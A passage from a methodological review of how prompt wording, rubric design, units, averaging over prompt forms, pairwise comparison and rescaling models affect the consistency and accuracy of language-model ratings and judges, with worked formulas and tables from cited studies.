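These percentages describe differences in error between prompts, not in the marks themselves. By a related measure, the prompt explained only 2.0% of the variance in individual marks for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. Small shifts can still matter, because a prompt that lowers every mark by three points can raise the error considerably.

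The percentages also don't show whether a more detailed rubric helped. At one university, the best and worst combinations both used the full rubric, the best with GPT (an error of 9.74 marks) and the worst with Gemini (13.89). At another, Gemini did best with no rubric, provided it was given the spread of marks. Its error of 6.40 was only slightly below the 7.02 that would result from giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues conclude that no single prompt recipe works for all models. They report a gap of four to five marks between the best and worst combinations, but this exaggerates the effect of the prompt because the two always came from different models. They also chose the best prompts using the same essays on which they measured the error.

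Tests on questions with right answers have also had mixed results. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that named the task and the possible answers. Adding this information reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 14.4 to 0.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but increased it from 5.1 to 11.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B on film reviews. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) associates technical terms and explicit instructions with more stable results, and an automatic tool that added them cut variance by up to 40.7%. That figure is for writing code, where precise specifications clearly help, and may not apply to ratings.

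### One rubric or separate criteria

To score a broad quality such as "good writing", a researcher can describe it in one rubric and ask for one score, or divide it into criteria and score each separately.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND, 2026) compared both approaches on four sets of expert-graded material. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. For school essays and for responses to harmful requests, another model split the rubric into weighted criteria. For biology answers and records of AI agents ordering DNA, the judge checked a list of required items one by one. The table shows the published errors, averaged over the five models and adjusted for the length of each scale. An error of 0 means perfect agreement with the experts.

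| Material | Error, single rubric | Error, separate criteria or items |
|---|---|---|
| School essays (PERSUADE) | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| Responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.119 | 0.257 |
| Biology answers (BioTAQ) | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| DNA orders by AI agents (TwistDNA) | 0.058 | 0.092 |

The single rubric did better on three of the four. On the biology answers, checking items separately reduced error for the two mini models and especially for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

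The essay and HarmBench results are weak evidence against separate criteria in general. The researchers set the criteria's weights using artificial examples, and they think the weights fitted those examples too closely to work well on real material. With better weights, separate criteria might have matched the single rubric.

The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is the difference between stronger and weaker models that used the same rubric, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. It does not measure the benefit of having a rubric, because every model in the study used one.

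Adding detail to a rubric could also increase errors. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite each rubric with clearer criteria, examples and a decision procedure. This made little difference for most models on school essays, but on HarmBench the errors rose from 0.10–0.15 to 0.44–0.52. Four of the five models ended up with an error of 0.436 or 0.437. This would happen if the new rubric led them to give nearly every response the same score, but Dev and colleagues don't report whether it did.

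In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding context and scored examples improved one model's agreement with human raters but not another's. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put all the texts in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. On one set of school essays, with five criteria scored in separate prompts, adding context and three scored essays raised GPT-4o's average tau from 0.45 to 0.54 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.54 to 0.52. Across their experiments, more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement.

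The number of levels also matters, because a judge must be able to tell each level's description apart from its neighbours. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people and models graded research reports against criteria using either two grades (met and not met) or three (adding partly met). They agreed much better with two grades (0.72 to 0.76 out of 1) than with three (0.53 to 0.57). The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But chance agreement is also lower with three equally common grades (about 0.33) than with two (0.50), which could explain much of the gap.

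### A definition is also open to rewording

The wording of a definition in the prompt can also change the answer. In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-Chat, a now outdated 13-billion-parameter model, score hotel reviews for information overload. When they changed the definition of information overload in the prompt, the new scores correlated at 0.539 with the old ones, so the two sets shared about 29% of their variance. Part of this change was legitimate if the new definition also meant something slightly different.

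Yang and colleagues propose measuring the concept from the model's internal activations instead. They add a description of high overload to a sample of reviews, then a description of low overload, and find the main direction in which the activations differ. A review's score is its position along that direction. After a change of definition, the method's scores correlated at 0.958 with the original ones. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models.

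More recent judges are also sensitive to how a rubric is presented. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics for GPT-4o-mini without changing the criteria. Scores tended to shift more under methods that gave the model the raw rubric than under a method that first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusted the distribution of scores.

The numbers attached to the levels can affect a model's ratings even when every level has a description. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the descriptions but reversed their numbers, then converted the scores back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the original ones no better than two identical runs agreed with each other. The reversal affected every judge to some extent.

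*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could also do this for a perfect judge. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that judges react to the rubric's wording, although the paper treats it partly as evidence that they do.

### The missing experiment on units

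No published experiment appears to have changed the unit of a rating and nothing else in the prompt. The closest is *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), which rewrites quantities in maths problems, such as changing 2 metres to 200 centimetres. But these problems have right answers, and the unit required for the answer never changes.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. Models made more mistakes when the two quantities were close, and their errors fitted rough rules about the numbers and units better than exact conversion to one unit. A model might similarly give inconsistent answers when asked for a rate per 1,000 people and per 10,000 people, even though the conversion is simple. This is a reason to test units instead of assuming that models handle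 them correctly.

An experiment could ask a model about 50 activities, from cycling to vaping, using three versions of the prompt. The first would ask how harmful each activity is from 0 to 10. The second would name the dimension, population, comparison and period but keep the 0–10 scale. The third would also state the unit. The experiment would reword each version in the same ways and run every prompt several times.

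The researcher couldn't compare the spread of the answers directly, because a point and a case are different quantities. A fairer measure is the share of the total variance that comes from wording:

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

If $S$ fell when the prompt named the dimension and the other conditions, but fell no further when it added the unit, the unit would not have made the answers more consistent. A few activities with very high counts could inflate the variance between items and make $S$ look small, so the researcher should also check how often the rewordings change the order of the activities. Including some activities whose effects are well known would show whether the unit also made the answers more accurate.

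### Where a precise question misleads

Specifying a dimension and unit can change the question into one that people didn't want answered. A parent who asks whether social media is harmful may care about sleep, bullying or loneliness. An estimate of 6 extra diagnoses of depression per 1,000 doesn't measure any of these, and a low estimate could make social media seem safe. The researcher can ask a separate question about each dimension, but adding up the answers requires deciding how much each harm matters, and choosing units doesn't settle that.

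The choice of unit can also favor one side of a dispute. A researcher might turn "How harmful is legal assisted dying?" into the number of patients per 1,000 deaths who choose it under pressure from relatives. That question is factual and important, but someone who believes that doctors should never help a patient to die would object to the practice even if the number were zero, and the unit leaves out that objection. Models might all give similarly low figures even if their answers to the original question differ.

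A count such as "6 extra diagnoses per 1,000" can look like a precise measurement even if the model had little evidence for it. An answer of 5 or 10 may also partly reflect the tendency to favor certain numbers that Licht and colleagues found. The invented range from −4 to 20 is more informative because it expresses uncertainty about whether social media causes or prevents depression. Researchers can check such ranges on questions with known answers, where about 90% of the model's 90% ranges should contain the correct answer.

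Greater agreement doesn't mean more accurate answers. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They had Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left it at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the disputed ones.

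The judges' agreement with experts hardly changed, with a tau of 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with experts. Han and Kim explain that when a clause has several readings, the rewriting model may choose one the experts didn't intend. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the one that rewrote the clauses, which may have helped them interpret the new wording the same way.

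The social media prompt carries the same risk. If it said "diagnosed or suspected depression" without explaining "suspected", models might count different cases. A researcher could prevent this by limiting the question to hospital admissions, but the answers would then miss most of the depression the question was meant to cover.

### Asking the value question separately

Once a model has estimated the effect, a researcher can ask what should follow from it. The second prompt should state the facts, so that the answer no longer depends on the model's own estimate:

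> Suppose that three hours of social media a day causes 6 extra first diagnoses of depression per 1,000 teenagers a year, and that social media has no other effects on their health. Should the law bar 13- to 17-year-olds from using it?

Another way is to ask how many extra diagnoses would be enough to justify a ban. The researcher can then compare this threshold with the model's estimate. The table shows three invented models.

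| Model | Estimated extra diagnoses per 1,000 | Threshold for a ban | Supports a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | No |
| B | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 15 | 10 | Yes |

Models A and B give the same answers about the facts but weigh them differently, while A and C have the same threshold but give different answers about the facts. A single question about whether to ban social media would have grouped B with C and hidden the reasons for their answers.

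The value question is still subjective, so the wording, option order and scale can still affect the answer, as described earlier. If the model then has to name a threshold, the 6 in the prompt may also anchor its answer. Asking the yes-or-no version with several figures, such as 2, 6 and 20, avoids this and shows where the answer changes.

Some models may answer that no number of diagnoses would justify a ban, for instance because the decision belongs to families. The prompt should allow this answer. Otherwise, these models might name a very high threshold and appear to be weighing harms that they treat as irrelevant.

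## Averaging over prompts, comparing pairs and rescaling

Even when a question states its dimension and unit, a model's answers may differ between equivalent ways of asking it. Researchers have three remaining remedies: they can average the answers over several forms of the question, have the model compare items in pairs, and convert ratings from different forms to a common scale.

### Averaging over forms

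Let $\sigma_{\text{form}}$ be the standard deviation of a model's average rating across equivalent forms, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between repeated runs of one form. If a researcher picks $F$ forms at random and runs each one $R$ times, the standard error of the overall mean (its typical distance from the average over all possible forms) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{form}}^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{F R}}$$

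Suppose $\sigma_{\text{form}}$ is 1.0 and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.6, in points on a 0–10 scale. The error from 20 calls then depends heavily on how the researcher divides them.

| Forms | Runs per form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.26 |

Running one form 20 times removes nearly all the sampling noise but doesn't reduce the effect of that form. Using 20 forms once each gives the smallest error, but the researcher can't tell how much of the spread comes from the forms and how much from noise. Running each form twice lets the researcher separate the two, with slightly less precision. Reducing the error to 0.25 this way would take 19 forms, or 38 calls per item.

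In real data, too, variation between repeated runs is often the smaller part of the problem. In Huang's study of moral dilemma ratings, sampling noise made up at most 28% of the variance across forms in every configuration. For coding tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. If these are correlations between runs of the same problem, even unlimited reruns would remove only 5% to 41% of the variance in scores.

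Huang's data also suggest varying the wording of the question and the direction of the scale. The wording (whether an action was acceptable, right or something one should do) accounted for 44.6% of the variance between forms. The direction of the scale accounted for 19.9%, the combination of the two for 25.3%, and the number of points for only 2–3%. Averaging only over scales of different lengths would therefore have left most of the inconsistency.

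*Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked models each World Values Survey question in 6 to 20 paraphrases and pooled the answers into one distribution, which it reports was more stable. Some of the variation it averaged out came from trivial differences in the prompts, such as whether "God" was capitalized.

The formula covers only errors that differ between forms. Suppose every form lists the favourable answers last, and the model's preference for late answers adds 0.5 points each time. With ten forms and two runs each, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.118}$, or about 0.61, and adding more forms cannot bring it below 0.5. The researcher has to include forms in which the bias works the other way, as with flipped yes-or-no questions.

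Averaging can also go wrong if one of the forms isn't equivalent to the others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested several prompts on a multiple-choice knowledge test. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers to it ran too long and were cut off. Without that prompt, wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

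### How many forms are enough

The formula needs a value for $\sigma_{\text{form}}$, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate the number of prompts from a trial run:

1. Choose an acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. They suggest one percentage point of accuracy, exceeded at most 10% of the time.
2. List the changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrased instructions, different answer labels and extra spaces.
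3. Run a fairly cheap model on many random combinations of these changes (they used 100) and treat the results as the truth. Then find the smallest number of prompts whose mean and variance nearly always come close enough to it.
4. Run every model on that number of prompts and report the spread as well as the mean.

The study tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three benchmarks with right answers. The number of prompts required depended on both the model and the benchmark, so there is no standard number. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper estimate for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Using the smaller model would make the trial cheaper, but the study didn't test whether the estimate also holds for questions of opinion.

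The method can underestimate the number because it draws the smaller sets of prompts from the same 100 that define the truth. A set of all 100 would have no error by construction. At 50 prompts, the error looks about 29% smaller than it would if the truth were defined by an unlimited supply of prompts.

Messing recommends a small trial that varies everything the researcher might average over, including the judge. On AILuminate, a benchmark for the safety of models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% arose because wording affected the judges differently, which a researcher with only one judge would see as an ordinary effect of wording.

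On AILuminate, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many judgments as one prompt and one judge, and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

Adding more items does not make up for using too few forms. Messing also had models judge contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With one judge, one prompt and a sample of 2,000 contests, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

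### Whether averaging improves the ratings

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (Thelwall, 2025) tested whether averaging over prompts also brings ratings closer to a person's. Gemma 3 27B scored 2,780 journal articles in health and life sciences from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. Thelwall ran each of 58 prompts ten times and used rank correlation to compare the average scores with his own ratings.

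The prompts fell into groups whose members differed only in details such as the choice of "score", "rate", "grade" or "assess". For 15 of these groups, Thelwall compared ten runs of one prompt with ten runs spread over the group. The mixture did better than the group's average prompt in all 15, by 0.009 to 0.050. It also matched or beat the group's best prompt in 11, though never by more than 0.018. Mixing prompts is useful in practice because a researcher without human ratings cannot know which prompt is best.

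For five other models, Thelwall ran each prompt once and then averaged all 58 scores. The table gives the rank correlations with his ratings.

| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Average of all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.210 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.185 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Magistral | 0.013 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

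These gains look much larger, but they come from comparing 58 calls with one. Running a single prompt 58 times would probably have produced some of the improvement, because an average can separate articles that all receive three stars in a single run. The Gemma results are a fairer test because both sides used ten calls.

Allowing fractional scores had a similar effect. In one run with whole numbers, Gemma gave three stars to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles. When the prompt allowed "a value between", Gemma used 14 to 18 different scores, and the average correlation was 0.377, compared with 0.348 for the same prompts without that phrase. The fractional scores were less consistent, however, with repeated runs disagreeing in 29.3% of cases instead of 3.1%. Fractions made GPT-4.1-mini's results worse, although in the journal version Thelwall (2026) reports that they helped most of the models.

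All these comparisons concern the ranking of the articles, and Thelwall says that averaging doesn't make a score more likely to match the expert's. If a model gives three stars to nearly everything, the average stays near three even for a one-star article. The human ratings also came from one person, so the correlations partly reflect his judgement.

### Averaging over models, personas and criteria

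A researcher can widen the sample further by varying the model and the persona it adopts, such as an expert or a sceptic. Five models, 20 phrasings and four personas make 400 calls per question. This can be worthwhile for an important evaluation, but an average over five models isn't the stance of any of them. Variation across personas is even harder to interpret, because a prompt that asks for a sceptic's view is meant to change the answer. The resulting spread isn't noise, and it may differ greatly from the disagreement among real experts.

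Models trained on similar text are also likely to make similar mistakes. If each of $M$ models has a typical error $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the average of five independent models would have an error of 0.45. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is 0.77, and even an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 0.71.

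*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey for the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, gives an example of an error that models share. Eight models choosing between "Response A" and "Response B" picked B about 61% of the time overall. A vote among models that all favour B would keep that preference and could strengthen it.

Another option is to average over criteria. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, suggests having a model devise one or two dozen criteria and using the same ones for every text. Each text gets a score from 1 to 10 on each criterion, in a separate call, and its grade is the average of those scores. For a poem, the criteria might include a strong first line and a convincing ending. According to the post, even somewhat arbitrary criteria would make the grade more consistent, though they might make it less accurate.

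The post offers no data, but the arithmetic supports its claim for independent noise. If each score varies by 0.6 points between runs, the average of 16 varies by 0.15. Averaging 16 requests for one overall grade would reduce the noise equally, without changing what the grade measures. Separate criteria are better only if they capture qualities that a single grade misses, and in the RAND comparison they brought judges closer to experts on just one of four sets of material. Averaging them also doesn't remove a bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for scores of 7 and 8.

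### Comparing pairs

A model that uses the numbers on a scale inconsistently may still be able to say which of two essays is clearer. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into positions on one scale. It gives each item $i$ a position $z_i$ and assumes that the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model prefers essay A to essay B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 67%. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the values of $e^{z}$ for A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. The formula then predicts that the model will prefer A to C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%. If the model usually prefers C to A, no single scale can describe its choices. With more essays, software finds the positions that best fit all the comparisons.

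The probabilities depend only on the differences between positions, so adding the same amount to every $z_i$ doesn't change them. The method can therefore rank ten essays without showing whether any of them is good.

The way a comparison is presented also affects the answer. Licht and colleagues asked for each comparison in four versions, swapping the order of the texts and their labels. In one example, the probability of preferring the same text was 99.6%, 30.1%, 80.3% and 65.1% in the four versions. They used the average, 68.8%.

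Licht and colleagues found that comparisons worked better than taking the model's most likely ratings, which bunch together. But the probability-weighted mean of the ratings usually did at least as well as comparisons. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five scored examples in the prompt, measured against a scale built from people's own comparisons.

| Texts | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, ratings | Error, pairs | Error, ratings |
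|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative campaign adverts | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted ratings ordered the texts more accurately than pairwise comparisons on all three sets, even though the human scale also came from comparing pairs. On two sets, however, the model's comparisons reproduced the distances between texts more accurately. The better method therefore depends on whether the researcher needs those distances or only the order.

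Messing's results on Chatbot Arena follow a similar pattern. With one judge and one prompt, comparisons agreed with human voters slightly more often than ratings (68.3% versus 67.0%). After averaging over three judges and five prompts, ratings agreed more often than comparisons (72.5% versus 69.6%). A plausible reason is that an average of many ratings, like a probability-weighted mean, recovers slight preferences that are lost in a single whole-number rating.

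Comparing pairs also takes more calls than rating. Rating 100 essays once takes 100 calls, but comparing every pair once takes 4,950, or 19,800 if each pair is compared in all four versions. Comparing each essay with only about 20 others reduces this to 1,000 pairs and 4,000 calls.

A ranking from pairs also depends on the prompt's wording. Padolsey had a model compare haiku in pairs and ranked them by Elo, a chess rating system based on much the same idea as Bradley–Terry. Changing only the comparison prompt substantially reshuffled the ranking, giving a "crossover score" of 66, where lower is better. Padolsey doesn't give the score's maximum or report how much the ranking changed when the prompt stayed the same, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. He recommends rating each item separately against clear criteria, which fits the results from Licht and colleagues.

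### Anchoring vignettes

Two people with the same view may choose different numbers because one reserves the top of the scale for extreme cases. Survey researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for their own answer. These vignettes are unrelated to the anchoring effect, in which a number in the prompt shifts answers toward it.

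For the question about assisted dying, the vignettes could describe three fictional people. Ana opposes it in every case, Ben would allow it for terminally ill adults if two doctors approve, and Carla would allow it for any adult who asks. The model rates how strongly each person supports legalisation, then rates its own support.

| Form | Ana | Ben | Carla | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
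| First wording | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Second wording | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The model's own rating rises by two points but stays between its ratings of Ben and Carla. It is $(6-5)/(9-5) = 0.25$ of the way from Ben to Carla under the first wording and $(8-7)/(10-7) = 0.33$ under the second. Most of the apparent change therefore came from how the model used the scale. Unlike scored examples, the vignettes give the model no scores to copy.

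The correction assumes that the model uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for its own view, and that it interprets the vignettes the same way under both wordings. A loaded term such as "assisted suicide" could violate the first assumption if it lowered the model's support but not its rating of Ben. The method also fails if the model ranks the three people in the wrong order.

Vignettes add relatively few calls when a researcher has many items to evaluate. With 100 essays and ten forms, using three fixed essays as vignettes adds only 30 ratings to 1,000, though the researcher should repeat them to reduce noise. For a single stance question, three vignettes quadruple the number of calls. No study described here tests vignettes on language models, so the benefit is predicted from surveys of people.

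### The graded response model

A statistical model can also estimate how strictly a judge uses a scale under each wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model, which comes from educational testing. The probability that text $j$ receives a score of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

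Here $\theta_j$ is the text's quality as the judge perceives it, and this quality is the same for every prompt. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the scores separate better texts from worse ones.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and a text has a quality of 0.8. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5 under one prompt and 1.0 under another, the probability of getting at least a 4 is 65% under the first and 40% under the second. The scores differ because the judge is stricter under the second prompt, while the estimated quality stays the same.

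Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each judge the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. For each version, they measured how widely $\theta$ varied among texts with the same score. They counted a judge as consistent if the standard deviation of this spread across versions was at most 10% of its average. No judge met their criteria for both consistency and reliability on every quality they tested. On news summaries, GPT-4o met both criteria for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but not for coherence.

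This test can miss the problem that rescaling is meant to solve. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, texts that shared a score would still share one, and the spread within each group wouldn't change. The judge would pass the test even though it had become stricter. The thresholds would show the shift, but Choi and colleagues avoid comparing them between judges because some judges never use certain scores.

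From further tests on chatbot dialogues, the researchers conclude that detailed instructions make judges more consistent and that step-by-step reasoning helps further. This doesn't hold for every judge. In ratings of how natural a reply sounded, GPT-4o's inconsistency fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 with reasoning added, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.11 to 0.21 and then 0.47.

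The study uses the graded response model to diagnose judges, but a researcher could also use the estimates of $\theta$ as rescaled scores. These scores would still contain any error that all the prompts share, because the estimate of the text's quality would include it. Reliable estimates require many texts, each scored under several prompts. A single stance question provides only one item, so the researcher would have to ask many related questions and assume that they all measure the same attitude.
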